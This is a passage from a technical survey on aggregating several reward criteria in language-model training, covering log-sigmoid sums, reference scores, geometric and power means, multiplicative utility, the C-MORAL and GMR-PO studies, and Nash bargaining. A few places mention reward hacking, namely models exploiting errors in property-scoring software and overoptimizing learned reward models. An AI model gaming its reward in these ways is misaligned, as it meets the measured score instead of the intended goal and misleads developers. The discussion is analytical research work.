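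*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* found that, in its runs on Gemma2-2B, σ(r − r_ref) tracked the win rate given by a separate judge up to about 0.8 and less closely above that. This unreliability does limited harm for one criterion under the log-sigmoid transform, since going from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.22 to the reward. It matters more with many criteria, because ten probabilities of 0.8 have a product of 0.11, while ten of 0.99 have a product of 0.90. The scores are therefore least reliable in the range that separates an output that probably fails at least one criterion from one that probably meets them all.

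An alternative is to replace the score with a rank. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scored 100 outputs for each of ten prompts with a helpfulness reward model and found that scores and ranks did not match on most prompts, and that the size of the mismatch varied between prompts. Its method uses the share of the starting model's outputs that score lower than a given output. This share stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, so neither the unknown constant nor the scale matters.

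Adding the logarithms of such shares over several criteria would give a rule of the same form as the log-sigmoid sum, though Balashankar and colleagues tested their method on only one criterion at a time. The estimate is also imprecise when the share is small. With 100 samples, their error bound is about 0.14 at 95% confidence. An output that scores below all 100 samples gets a share of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so a practical version would need to set a minimum share above zero.

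### Choosing the reference score

The reference score sets the level at which an output counts as good. *Reward Model Aggregation* (Wang et al., 2023), an earlier workshop paper, stressed the need for proper reference values. If the reference is too high, nearly every output falls far below it, where the transform is almost a straight line and so has almost no effect. If it is too low, the reward flattens while the outputs are still poor, so improving them further adds little reward.

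In the full paper, Wang and colleagues used different references for different purposes:

| Training goal | Reference for helpfulness | Reference for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion alone | 85th percentile | Variations of "I can't answer that" |
| Both, best-of-n sampling | Median | Median |
| Both, reinforcement learning | 75th percentile | Median |

The percentiles refer to the scores of the starting model's outputs for the same prompt. To estimate them, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They assumed the scores are normally distributed, so the 75th percentile is about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores for a prompt are skewed, the estimate will be inaccurate.

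"Good" means something different under each of these references. A refusal is a fairly fixed standard of safety, while the median only marks what is typical of the starting model. If that model usually gives dangerous answers to a prompt, the median answer is dangerous too, and an output can beat it without being safe. The formula then gives the probability that an output is better than usual on every criterion, which is a weaker condition than being acceptable on every criterion.

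The reference score also acts as an implicit weight. Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights, arguing that weights would have no clear interpretation, and adjust the references instead. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because the best weighted sum had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6. For best-of-n, they kept both references at the median because equal weights had worked best. They say these choices are probably not optimal.

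Suppose an output scores 1 on both criteria and both references are zero. Both slopes are 0.27, so the criteria trade one for one. Lowering the first reference to −2 cuts the first slope to 0.05, so one unit of the second criterion now offsets 5.7 units of the first. For an output that scores −6 on both criteria, the same change only lowers the first slope from 0.998 to 0.98. A reference therefore acts as a weight that varies between outputs and has the least effect on the worst ones. It also can't raise a slope above 1, so a developer who wants safety to count double for very unsafe outputs needs an ordinary weight as well. Such a weight can be interpreted as a number of judges, at least when it is a whole number. A weight of 2 squares the probability for that criterion, as if two independent judges had to approve.

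Wang and colleagues also tested each part of the transform separately, using only the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid performed the same as the raw reward, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt performed worse than the raw reward, probably because zero was too high for some prompts and too low for others. Only the two steps together improved on the raw reward. Because the ablation covers one criterion, it shows that the reference matters when the log-sigmoid is applied to a single reward, but not how much it matters when several rewards are combined to represent the probability that every criterion is met.

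One reference output per prompt can be enough. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* applied the plain logistic function to a single reward and got similar results with one reference output per prompt and with ten. Results were much worse without a reference.

### Whether the judgments are independent

Separate reward models give a probability for each criterion but not the probability that an output meets all of them, so Wang and colleagues have to assume that the judgments are independent given the prompt and the output. Once both are fixed, knowing a judge's verdict on helpfulness must not help predict the verdict on harmlessness. The derivation holds even if helpful outputs are less harmless on average, which they may well be.

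If the criteria are not independent, the product of their separate probabilities can be too high or too low. The true probability of meeting every criterion is at most the smallest of those probabilities, and at least 1 minus the sum of the failure probabilities, or zero if that is negative.

| Separate probabilities | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
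| 0.45 and 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Ten at 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The ranking in Wang and colleagues' example holds under any form of dependence, since 0.80 is well above 0.45, but the order of the second and third rows can change. If 65% of judges are lenient and approve of everything about an output while the rest reject everything, two probabilities of 0.65 mean a 65% chance of passing both. That output should then rank above the one with 0.45 and 0.99, but the product ranks it below.

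Overlapping criteria are another source of dependence. Suppose a checklist includes both "the answer is accurate" and "the answer contains no false statements". These are effectively the same criterion, so an answer with a 90% chance of meeting one has a 90% chance of meeting both, but the product is 0.81. The log-sigmoid sum, like a weighted sum, gives a criterion more weight if it is listed twice.

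The reward models can also share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that building reward models on base models with the same pretraining data limits their diversity, and Wang and colleagues trained both of theirs from one small model, T5-base. Suppose both true probabilities are 0.5, so the correct product is 0.25. If confident wording raises one score by 2 units, the product becomes 0.44. If it raises both by 2 units, the product becomes 0.78. Requiring two approvals gives little extra protection when the scores share errors, even if the judges are independent.

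### Whether training reaches the target

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between training that fails because the target distribution describes the wrong behavior and training that fails because the algorithm does not get close to the target. They also note that the target can be a distribution that a language model cannot represent. The log-sigmoid derivation concerns only the target.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the gap between the best achievable value of the training objective and the value a model reaches equals γ times the KL divergence of that model from the target. When γ is small, a model can therefore come very close to the best value and still be far from the target.

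Wang and colleagues used small values of γ, between about 0.014 and 0.11, in the joint helpfulness and harmlessness runs with the transform. At 0.014, a shortfall of only 0.01 in the objective corresponds to a divergence of 0.7. A model that always gives the same one of two outputs has this divergence from a target that gives each of them half the time.

These values also change the target, because the power 1/γ ranges from about 9 to 70, as if the output had to satisfy that many independent judges on both criteria. At a power of 9.4, the preference for (0.9, 0.9) over (0.45, 0.99) grows from 1.8:1 to about 280:1. At a power of 70, raising one criterion from 0.99 to 0.999 almost doubles an output's relative probability, so some of the sensitivity to tiny differences returns. Wang and colleagues explain that the transformed reward needs a weaker penalty to move the model equally far, because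 the reward no longer drives changes in the model once it has flattened.

The training algorithm can also alter the effect of the transform. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for training video generators, compared raw scores with scores passed through the logistic function. The logistic function is so flat at both ends that the scores within each group of outputs became almost identical, and training stalled. The log-sigmoid is flat only at the top, so training should stall in this way only when every output in a group already beats its reference by a wide margin.

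GRPO avoids the stall by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but this can also enlarge differences that the transform had made negligible. In a group of two outputs with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 on one criterion and equal scores on the rest, the log-sigmoid values differ by only 0.009, yet the normalized advantages are −0.71 and +0.71, the same as with raw scores. If the group also contains a clear failure, the standard deviation is much larger and the difference between the two good outputs stays small.

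Best-of-n sampling avoids these difficulties because it only has to pick the sampled output with the highest product. Wang and colleagues included it, with up to 191 samples, to separate the reward's effect from the optimizer's. Balashankar and colleagues treat best-of-n as a nearly optimal benchmark for win rate at a given KL divergence, and report that replacing scores with ranks helped PPO close its gap to that benchmark.

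### Where the rule departs from a logical AND

Balashankar and colleagues describe the rule as implicitly assuming a logical AND, with a heavy penalty for doing badly on any criterion. But even if every assumption holds, the size of that penalty depends on the other scores. When both scores are far below their references, p_i and p_j are close to zero, the trade-off rate (1 − p_i)/(1 − p_j) is close to 1, and the rule is nearly a plain sum. For example, outputs with scores of (−6, −2) and (−4, −4) both total −8 under a raw sum, and −8.13 and −8.04 under the transform. With γ = 1, the second is favored by only 1.1 to 1. In this region a gain in helpfulness roughly makes up for an equal loss in harmlessness, even though neither output would get any credit under a logical AND. The Inada transformation has the same weakness below its threshold, but an exponential penalty for losses does not.

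The rule can also prefer an output that fails one criterion to an output that passes both. If passing means being more likely than not to beat the reference, an output with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.65 passes both criteria, and one with 0.45 and 0.99 fails the first. The products are 0.4225 and 0.4455, so the second output ranks higher. This happens because the rule maximizes the chance that a judge approves of everything and does not check whether each score is above a threshold. Wang and colleagues do use a threshold in their joint evaluation, where an output counts as a success if both of its scores from a separate reward model exceed the median for the starting model. Their training reward and their evaluation therefore use different definitions of meeting both criteria.

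The product also depends on the number of criteria. Ten criteria at 0.9 give 0.35, about the same as one criterion at 0.35 and nine near 1, and twenty at 0.9 give 0.12. This is correct as a probability, since ten independent 10% risks give a 65% chance of at least one failure. But the formula ignores how bad each failure would be. Ten slight doubts about style can lower the score as much as one probable safety failure, and on a longer checklist, many such doubts can lower it more. Separate weights could correct this, but someone would have to choose them by hand.

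Finally, training averages the reward over prompts, and an average of logarithms differs from the logarithm of an average. The two models from the previous section, one failing on both criteria at once and the other on one at a time, get the same average reward here too. With reference scores of zero, however, the first model's outputs have a 53% chance on average of being good on both criteria, compared with 27% for the second model's. This does not affect the ideal solution, which treats each prompt separately. But a real model has limited capacity and may have to do worse on some prompts to do better on others. In that case the log-sigmoid sum does not favor the first pattern, whereas an average of the products of the sigmoids would.

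## Products and geometric means of one output's scores

The log-sigmoid sum is the logarithm of a product of probabilities. A developer can also use a product as the reward directly. If s1 to sn are an output's scores on n criteria, and none is negative, the product is

P = s1·s2·…·sn.

The geometric mean is its n-th root, G = P^(1/n). The weighted geometric mean gives each criterion an exponent,

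G_w = s1^w1·s2^w2·…·sn^wn,

where the weights add up to 1. All of these rules combine the scores of a single output, whereas the Nash product multiplies a policy's average scores.

In a product, unlike in a sum of separately curved scores, the gain from raising one score depends on the others. Raising helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.09 to the product if harmlessness is 0.9, only 0.001 if harmlessness is 0.01, and nothing if it is zero. The product is a logical AND in the exact sense that it is above zero only when every score is, but it is less strict among outputs with no zero scores.

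### From the arithmetic mean to the minimum

The geometric mean belongs to a family called power means. The power mean of order p is

M_p = ((s1^p + s2^p + … + sn^p)/n)^(1/p).

The power mean of order 1 is the arithmetic mean, which ranks outputs the same way as an equally weighted sum. Order −1 is the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but the power mean approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p goes to negative infinity, it approaches the output's lowest score. Lowering p lowers the result unless all the scores are equal.

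In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) use power means to pool the probability distributions of several models. They describe the order of the mean as an optimism parameter, since a high order emphasizes the highest values and a low order the lowest. They prove that only orders from 0 to 1 always give the pooled model at least the average log-likelihood of its members. This result is about predictions, so it doesn't justify using those orders with rewards.

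The table applies four members of the family to three outputs.

| Rule | D (1, 0.1) | E (0.9, 0.3) | F (0.5, 0.5) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | E |
| Geometric mean | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.50 | E |
| Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | F |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | F |

If the pass mark is 0.4 on both criteria, only F is acceptable. The geometric mean moves D from second place to last, but it still ranks E, which fails a criterion, above F.

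The slopes explain the difference. A small rise in score j changes the power mean by

∂M_p/∂s_j = (1/n)·(M_p/s_j)^(1−p),

which for the geometric mean is G/(n·s_j). The trade-off rate is therefore (s_j/s_i)^(1−p) units of component j per unit of component i. At D, one more unit of the second component is worth 1 unit of the first under the arithmetic mean, 10 under the geometric mean and 100 under the harmonic mean.

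Under the unweighted geometric mean, a 1% gain on one criterion makes up for a 1% loss on another, whatever the scores are. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, contrasts this constant percentage trade-off with the constant absolute trade-off of a weighted sum. He gives wealth and breathable air as an example where a sum goes wrong, because the money needed to make up for losing some air depends on how much air is left.

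On a graph with one criterion on each axis, the lines of equal reward are straight for a weighted sum and L-shaped for the minimum. For a product they are hyperbolas, which never reach the axes. Because hyperbolas curve, a product can select some outputs that no weighted sum can. But the logarithm of G_w is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so G_w has the same limitation on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the model can also give an output with scores (0.3, 0.9), the mirror image of E. Whatever the weights, the logarithms of G_w for E and its mirror image average log 0.52, so one of the two always scores at least 0.52, and F, which scores 0.50, is never selected.

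The minimum does not have this problem. If every criterion has the same pass mark, an output's minimum score reaches that mark exactly when all its scores do, so an output that passes every criterion always ranks above one that fails any. A developer can also make any output on the Pareto front win, provided its scores are positive, by dividing every output's score on each criterion by the chosen output's score on that criterion. The chosen output's minimum is then 1, and another output can match that only if it scores at least as well on every criterion.

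The disadvantage of the minimum is that it ignores every score except the lowest. Outputs with scores of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) tie, although the second is better. The minimum also requires all scores to be on the same scale. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and harmlessness from 0 to 100, the helpfulness score will nearly always be the lower one.

A smooth minimum gives some credit to the other scores:

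S = −(1/k)·log(e^(−k·s1) + e^(−k·s2) + … + e^(−k·sn)).

The smooth minimum's slope for score j is e^(−k·s_j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so the slopes add up to 1. If k is large, nearly all of the total slope falls on the lowest score. At D, the lower score gets 99.99% of the total with k = 10 but only 71% with k = 1. The geometric mean's slopes at D are 0.16 and 1.58, so the lower score gets 91% of their total. With k = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, the smooth minimum puts a smaller share of its slope on the lower score than the geometric mean does.

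Reinforcement learning uses only the value of the reward, not these slopes. The slopes matter because they determine how much the rewards of two sampled outputs differ when their scores differ slightly.

One low score reduces a geometric mean less when there are more criteria, so on a long checklist the mean can hide a severe failure. Suppose an output scores 1 on nine criteria and 0.1 on the tenth. Its minimum is 0.1 and its harmonic mean is 0.53, but its geometric mean is 0.79, the same as that of an output that scores 0.79 on all ten.

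### Zero points and floors

Multiplying every output's score on one criterion by the same positive constant multiplies every product by that constant, so the ranking stays the same. It does not matter whether harmlessness runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Adding a constant does matter. If c is added to both scores, the product becomes

(s1 + c)·(s2 + c) = s1·s2 + c·(s1 + s2) + c².

As the added constant c grows, the ranking depends more on the sum of the scores. Once c exceeds 1.5, D ranks above F, as it does under the arithmetic mean. Subtracting a constant penalizes low scores more. With 0.2 subtracted from every score, E's product is 0.07 and F's is 0.09, so F ranks first.

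The unknown constant in Bradley–Terry scores would therefore make a product of raw scores penalize a single low score heavily on some prompts and behave almost like a plain sum on others. The scores can also be negative, so a product can rank a bad output above a good one. An output that scores (−6, −2) against references of zero fails both criteria but has a product of 12, while the acceptable output C, which scores (1.5, 1.5), has a product of only 2.25.

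Exponentiating each score first makes everything positive, but it also removes the reason for using a product. For two components,

(e^(r1)·e^(r2))^(1/2) = e^((r1 + r2)/2),

so the geometric mean ranks outputs exactly as the plain sum of r1 and r2 does. Output A, with scores of (6, −2), gets 7.4 and C gets 4.5. The logistic function of the score minus its reference is also always positive, but its upper limit of 1 puts C ahead of A.

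If one score is zero, the product is zero whatever the other scores are. When every output in a GRPO group has at least one zero score, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. A common remedy is a floor, a small positive number that replaces any lower score. The choice of floor determines the size of the penalty. An output with scores of 0.9 and 0 has a geometric mean of about 0.0095 with a floor of 0.0001 and about 0.095 with a floor of 0.01.

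How much the choice of floor matters depends on how the developer uses the geometric mean. If the mean itself is the reward, 0.0095 and 0.095 are both low compared with 0.9 for a good output. Their logarithms are −4.7 and −2.4, so the higher floor roughly halves the penalty if the reward is the logarithm.

Weights weaken the penalty further, because a criterion at the floor multiplies the reward by the floor raised to the power of the criterion's weight. With a floor of 0.0001, that factor is 0.01 for a weight of 0.5, 0.1 for a weight of 0.25 and 0.40 for a weight of 0.1. An output that scores 0 on a criterion with weight 0.1, and 1 on all the others, therefore ranks above one that scores 0.35 on every criterion.

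### The product and its logarithm

A product of scores, P, and its logarithm rank outputs identically, so best-of-n sampling picks the same output with either. Training with a KL penalty leads to different policies for the two, because the ideal policy depends on the size of the differences in reward. If π0 is the starting policy and γ is the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal policy is proportional to π0·P^(1/γ) when the reward is log P, and to π0·exp(P/γ) when the reward is P.

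The next table shows the effect for outputs A, B and C, using the logistic function of each score, γ = 1 and equal starting probabilities.

| Reward | Value for A and B | Value for C | C's probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.12 | 0.67 | 46% |
| Geometric mean | 0.34 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Logarithm of the product | −2.13 | −0.40 | 74% |
| Logarithm of the geometric mean | −1.06 | −0.20 | 54% |

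Lowering γ would raise all four percentages but would not make the rules equivalent. A product of probabilities lies between 0 and 1, so with γ = 1 it can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The logarithm of the product has no lower limit, so the ideal policy under that rule gives zero probability to an output whose product is zero.

The logarithm also separates low scores more than the product does. When the product rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the logarithmic reward increases by 2.3 and the product reward by only 0.009. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 increases them by 0.59 and 0.4 respectively. If every output for a prompt is poor, the product reward therefore gives the least bad one little advantage, unless group normalization enlarges the differences.

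Group normalization does not remove the difference between rewarding the product and rewarding its logarithm. For four outputs with products of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.001, the GRPO advantages are 0.77, 0.49, 0.21 and −1.46 with the product, and 0.54, 0.50, 0.45 and −1.50 with the logarithm. With the logarithm, one very bad output makes the advantages of the three good ones almost equal.

Averages over prompts also differ. The table below applies each rule to the logistic function of the scores for the two earlier models. One model's answers score (5, 5) or (−1, −1), and the other's score (5, −1) or (−1, 5).

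| Rule | Average when failures occur together | Average when failures occur separately |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Logarithm of the product | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Geometric mean | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Product | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Minimum | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Only the last three rules give a higher score to the model with the higher joint success rate. The geometric mean does so by a smaller margin than the product, although the two always rank individual outputs the same way.

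### Multiplicative utility

Decision analysts describe this difference by distinguishing value functions from utility functions. As Abbas explains, a value function only has to rank outcomes that are certain, so any increasing transformation of it works equally well. When outcomes are uncertain, the choice depends on averages, which require a utility function. To measure the utility of an outcome, an analyst asks a person to compare it with a gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes. The utility is the chance of the best outcome at which the person has no preference between the gamble and the outcome being measured.

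A product of scores and its logarithm rank individual outputs in the same order, so they are equivalent as value functions. They are different utilities, however, because maximizing the average of one can favor a different policy than maximizing the average of the other. Reinforcement learning maximizes an average over sampled outputs and prompts, so a developer who chooses between the product and its logarithm is choosing a utility, perhaps without noticing.

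Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's multiplicative utility function covers a range of possibilities in one formula:

1 + K·U = (1 + K·k1·u1)·(1 + K·k2·u2)·…·(1 + K·kn·un).

Here u_i is the utility of criterion i alone, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and U is the overall utility on the same scale. The constant k_i is the overall utility of an outcome that is best on criterion i and worst on all the others. The constant K follows from the requirement that U = 1 when every u_i is 1. With two criteria, the formula becomes

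U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + (1 − k1 − k2)·u1·u2.

If k1 and k2 add up to 1, the last term is zero and U is a weighted sum. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive, and a high score on one criterion adds more to U when the other score is also high. As k1 and k2 both approach 0, U approaches the plain product. If they add up to more than 1, K is negative, and a high score on one criterion can partly make up for a low score on the other. As k1 and k2 both approach 1, U approaches u1 + u2 − u1·u2, which behaves like a logical OR.

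The sum of k1 and k2 also determines which of two unreliable models has the higher average utility. Suppose one model fully meets both criteria on half of the prompts and neither on the rest, while another always meets exactly one. The first has an average utility of 0.5 whatever the constants are. The second, if it meets each criterion equally often, averages (k1 + k2)/2, which is 0.1 when both constants are 0.1, 0.5 when both are 0.5, and 0.9 when both are 0.9. Small constants therefore suit a developer who wants a logical AND. A developer who cannot say which model is better has no reason to replace a sum of the scores.

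*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives conditions under which a utility function over three or more criteria must be either additive or multiplicative. For at least one criterion, the trade-off between it and any other must not depend on the levels of the rest, and preferences among gambles on it alone must not depend on the fixed levels of the others. Keeney's earlier paper, *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, stresses that people can check such conditions, because each involves only two criteria at a time or gambles on one.

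The 1975 paper also shows that a multiplicative formula need not behave like an AND. Keeney measured the preferences of an executive at Woodward-Clyde, an engineering consulting firm, over a list of company goals. The executive was indifferent between having retained earnings at their best level with everything else at its worst, and taking a gamble with a 67% chance of everything at its best and a 33% chance of everything at its worst. This sets k for retained earnings at 0.67. The constants for all the goals added up to 4.505, so K was negative. The company's planning committee explained this by saying that high retained earnings would let the firm take care of its other goals later.

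A utility function can contain a product even if its trade-offs are those of a plain sum. Abbas gives the example of income x this year and y next year, worth x + β·y in total. An exponential utility for the total is −e^(−γ(x + βy)), which equals −e^(−γx)·e^(−γβy). When both amounts are certain, they trade off just as they do in the sum, as with exponentiated reward scores.

### C-MORAL: molecules with several required properties

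In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested these rules on language models that edit molecules written as text. The model receives a candidate drug and has to improve the properties that fall short, such as drug-likeness or toxicity, while keeping the others close to their original values and preserving most of the structure. Each task involves three to five properties.

The method converts every property into a score between 0 and 1. For a property v that needs improvement, the score is σ(α·(v − T)), which equals 0.5 when v is at the target T. The steepness α is inversely proportional to the improvement required, which makes properties in different units comparable. For a property that should stay the same, the score is a product of two logistic functions, one for each end of the allowed range. The GRPO version of the method takes the geometric mean of all the scores.

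The other version builds on GDPO and uses the smooth minimum with k = 1, because the separately normalized values are often negative, which rules out a geometric mean.

The table shows the paper's ablation on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Success means every property meant to improve did so by at least the required amount, and every other property stayed within its permitted range. Strict success means all properties reached near-optimal thresholds. Similarity compares the new molecule's structural features with the original's, and a score of 1 means they match.

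| Training | Success | Strict success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean of logistic scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum with logistic scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

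Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse. Gao, Jeon and colleagues attribute this to compensation: the model optimized a few easy properties at the expense of the others and of the original structure. Differences in scale could also have contributed under GRPO, because a property with a wide numerical range dominates an arithmetic mean. Changing a property's units does not affect the ranking by a geometric mean. But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because GDPO puts all the properties on the same scale and its arithmetic mean did even worse.

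The ablation does not test the arithmetic mean of logistic scores. This omission matters because the upper limit of the logistic function already restricts how much a high score can make up for a low one. In the earlier example, the arithmetic mean of the logistic values is 0.56 for A and 0.82 for C, so C wins without any multiplication. Averaging the logistic scores might therefore produce some of the increase from 24.2% to 48.9%.

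The test was also generous. The model produced 20 candidates for each molecule, and the 48.9% success rate is the share of molecules for which at least one candidate met all the requirements. The joint success rate of single outputs may be much lower. The same software computed the properties in training and in evaluation, so the test could not detect whether a model had learned to exploit the software's errors.

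Neither the geometric mean nor the smooth minimum, both non-linear rules, was consistently better. On the Mistral model, the geometric mean did better on both familiar combinations of properties (48.9% to 47.0%) and new ones (39.5% to 38.3%). On a Llama model, the smooth minimum did better on familiar combinations (43.4% to 40.3%), but the geometric mean did better on new ones (37.2% to 35.6%).

The paper's appendix explains the smooth minimum by describing its behavior at large k, where only the weakest property counts. The effect is milder at k = 1, where the weaker of two properties gets 73% of the slope if their normalized values are one unit apart and 95% if they are three units apart.

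The formula also shifts the advantages downward. An output that is exactly average on four properties gets an advantage of −log 4, or −1.39, and the group's mean advantage cannot be higher. Unless the implementation subtracts the mean again, training would lower the probability of most outputs it samples, including fairly good ones.

### GMR-PO: ranking what shoppers see

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from a ByteDance recommendation team, applies a geometric mean in a large online shopping service. Its recommendation model works similarly to a language model, choosing items one at a time to build a slate, the ordered list of products, videos, livestreams and advertisements that a user sees. The training method, Geometric-Mean Reward Policy Optimization (GMR-PO), is based on GRPO.

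The reward has four components, which estimate clicks, orders, sales value and later repurchases. For the first three, the method exponentiates the reward models' raw outputs. For each request it then samples 32 slates and rescales every component within the group:

(score − lowest in group)/(highest in group − lowest in group).

The method raises any score below 0.0001 to that value and combines the scores into one reward with a weighted geometric mean. It then normalizes this reward within the group and adds a separately normalized reward for business preferences, such as variety.

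Although the method first exponentiates the raw outputs, rescaling makes the geometric mean differ from a plain sum of them. Rescaling also cancels any constant added to a raw output for the whole group. But zero then means the lowest score among the 32 slates, which need not be bad. Even if all the slates are nearly equal on one component, the lowest gets the floor. With equal weights of 0.25, a slate with the highest score on three components and the lowest on the fourth gets a reward of 0.1, the same as a slate a tenth of the way up the range on all four.

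If scores are exponentiated before rescaling, the choice of floor can determine which output ranks first. When the raw scores of A, B and C are rescaled directly, C gets 0.44 on both criteria and a geometric mean of 0.44, while A and B have geometric means of 0.01. When the scores are exponentiated first, C's rescaled scores fall to 0.0108, because e^6 is much larger than e^1.5. C then beats A and B by only 0.0108 to 0.01, and raising the floor to 0.001 would put A and B ahead at 0.032. Outputs in real slates may differ less than these, but the example shows that the floor and the order of the steps are part of the rule's definition.

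The paper compares GMR-PO with three other training methods, all using the same model and reward models. The figures are relative gains in predicted scores over those of the slates the previous system had shown.

| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMR-PO | 0.077 | 0.313 | 0.287 |
| GRPO | 0.075 | 0.261 | 0.206 |
| GDPO | 0.149 | 0.252 | 0.105 |
| HERO | 0.077 | 0.249 | 0.131 |

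GMR-PO has the highest average gains for orders and sales value, but GDPO's gain for clicks is almost twice GMR-PO's. Across the three evaluation days, the standard deviations were 0.06 for GMR-PO's gains in orders and sales value and about 0.1 for GDPO's gain in sales value, and *OneTrans-GSR* does not treat the ranking as statistically established. It compares complete methods, so it does not isolate the effect of using a geometric mean instead of a sum. It also notes that geometric aggregation does not guarantee an improvement on every objective.

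*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GMPO, which has a similar name to GMR-PO but takes a geometric mean over the tokens of one response, the short pieces of text a model generates, rather than over criteria. For each token, GMPO divides the token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote the response. GRPO averages these ratios arithmetically, so a few extreme ones can destabilize training, and a geometric mean dampens them. For example, the arithmetic mean of 1, 1, 1 and 100 is 25.8, while the geometric mean is 3.2. GMR-PO uses the geometric mean for a different reason, its greater sensitivity to very low values. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends GMPO to power means over tokens, with an order between 0 and 1 that varies by response. In both GMPO and this extension, the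 response's reward is already a single number.

ByteDance also tested its full system on live traffic for a week. Sales value per user rose by 2.63% over the previous system, but the two systems differed in many ways besides the geometric mean. Two versions of the model in the same test provide better evidence about the reward scores. One was trained against a single reward model, and the other against three, with a small penalty where they disagreed. The single-model version had the larger predicted gain in sales value (33.7% against 28.7%) but the smaller real gain per user (1.41% against 2.63%). The paper describes this as consistent with errors in the learned scores, including possible overoptimization, but does not identify the cause. Both versions used the geometric mean, so multiplying the components did not prevent the gap between predicted and real gains.

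## The Nash product of a policy's average scores

The rules described so far give a score to each output. The Nash product gives a score to a whole policy. It averages each component over everything the policy produces, subtracts a baseline from each average and multiplies the results:

N(π) = (V1(π) − d1)·(V2(π) − d2)·…·(Vn(π) − dn).

Here V_i(π) is the average of component i over prompts and sampled outputs, and d_i is its baseline. The formula comes from economics, where it describes how people might divide the gains from an agreement.

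### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. Each possible agreement gives them a pair of utilities (u1, u2). Without an agreement they get the disagreement point (d1, d2). Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product (u1 − d1)·(u2 − d2), among those that leave neither person worse off than having no agreement.

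Suppose the two have $100 to divide and value each dollar equally. If both get nothing without a deal, the product x·(100 − x), where x is the first person's share in dollars, is largest at an even split. If the first person would have $20 without a deal, (x − 20)·(100 − x) is largest at x = 60, which is the $20 plus half of the remaining $80.

Nash derived the product from four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: no other agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
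- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Invariance to rescaling: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement, provided the disagreement point changes in the same way.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements other than the solution does not change the solution.

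The product is the only rule that satisfies all four. We can rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No available pair can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of such a pair and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. We can then enlarge the problem to include every pair that adds up to 2 or less. This larger problem is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality its solution is (1, 1). Removing the added pairs leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence it is still the solution.

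The proof relies on Nash's assumptions that people can choose between two agreements by lottery, such as a coin toss, and that each person values the lottery at its average utility. These assumptions make the set of available utility pairs convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's independence axiom with the condition that a person should not lose when the options expand in that person's favor. The resulting four axioms also lead to a unique solution, which gives both people the same fraction of the most each could gain. If all pairs that add up to 1 or less are available, both rules select (0.5, 0.5). If the second person can no longer get more than 0.5, Nash's solution stays the same, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's moves to (0.67, 0.33).

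### From a bargain to a ranking of policies

In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the idea to any number of people and to a ranking of all options, known as the Nash social welfare function. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted their axioms to policies. Each person has a reward function, V_i is that person's average total reward, and the baseline is zero. The adapted axioms keep Pareto optimality, replace symmetry with anonymity, and include a continuity condition that rules out jumps. Under the remaining axiom, the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between their values for each person. Mandal and Gan prove that only the Nash product, or an increasing function of it, satisfies all these axioms if every state has at least four available actions. Maximizing the lowest value violates Pareto optimality and the ratio condition.

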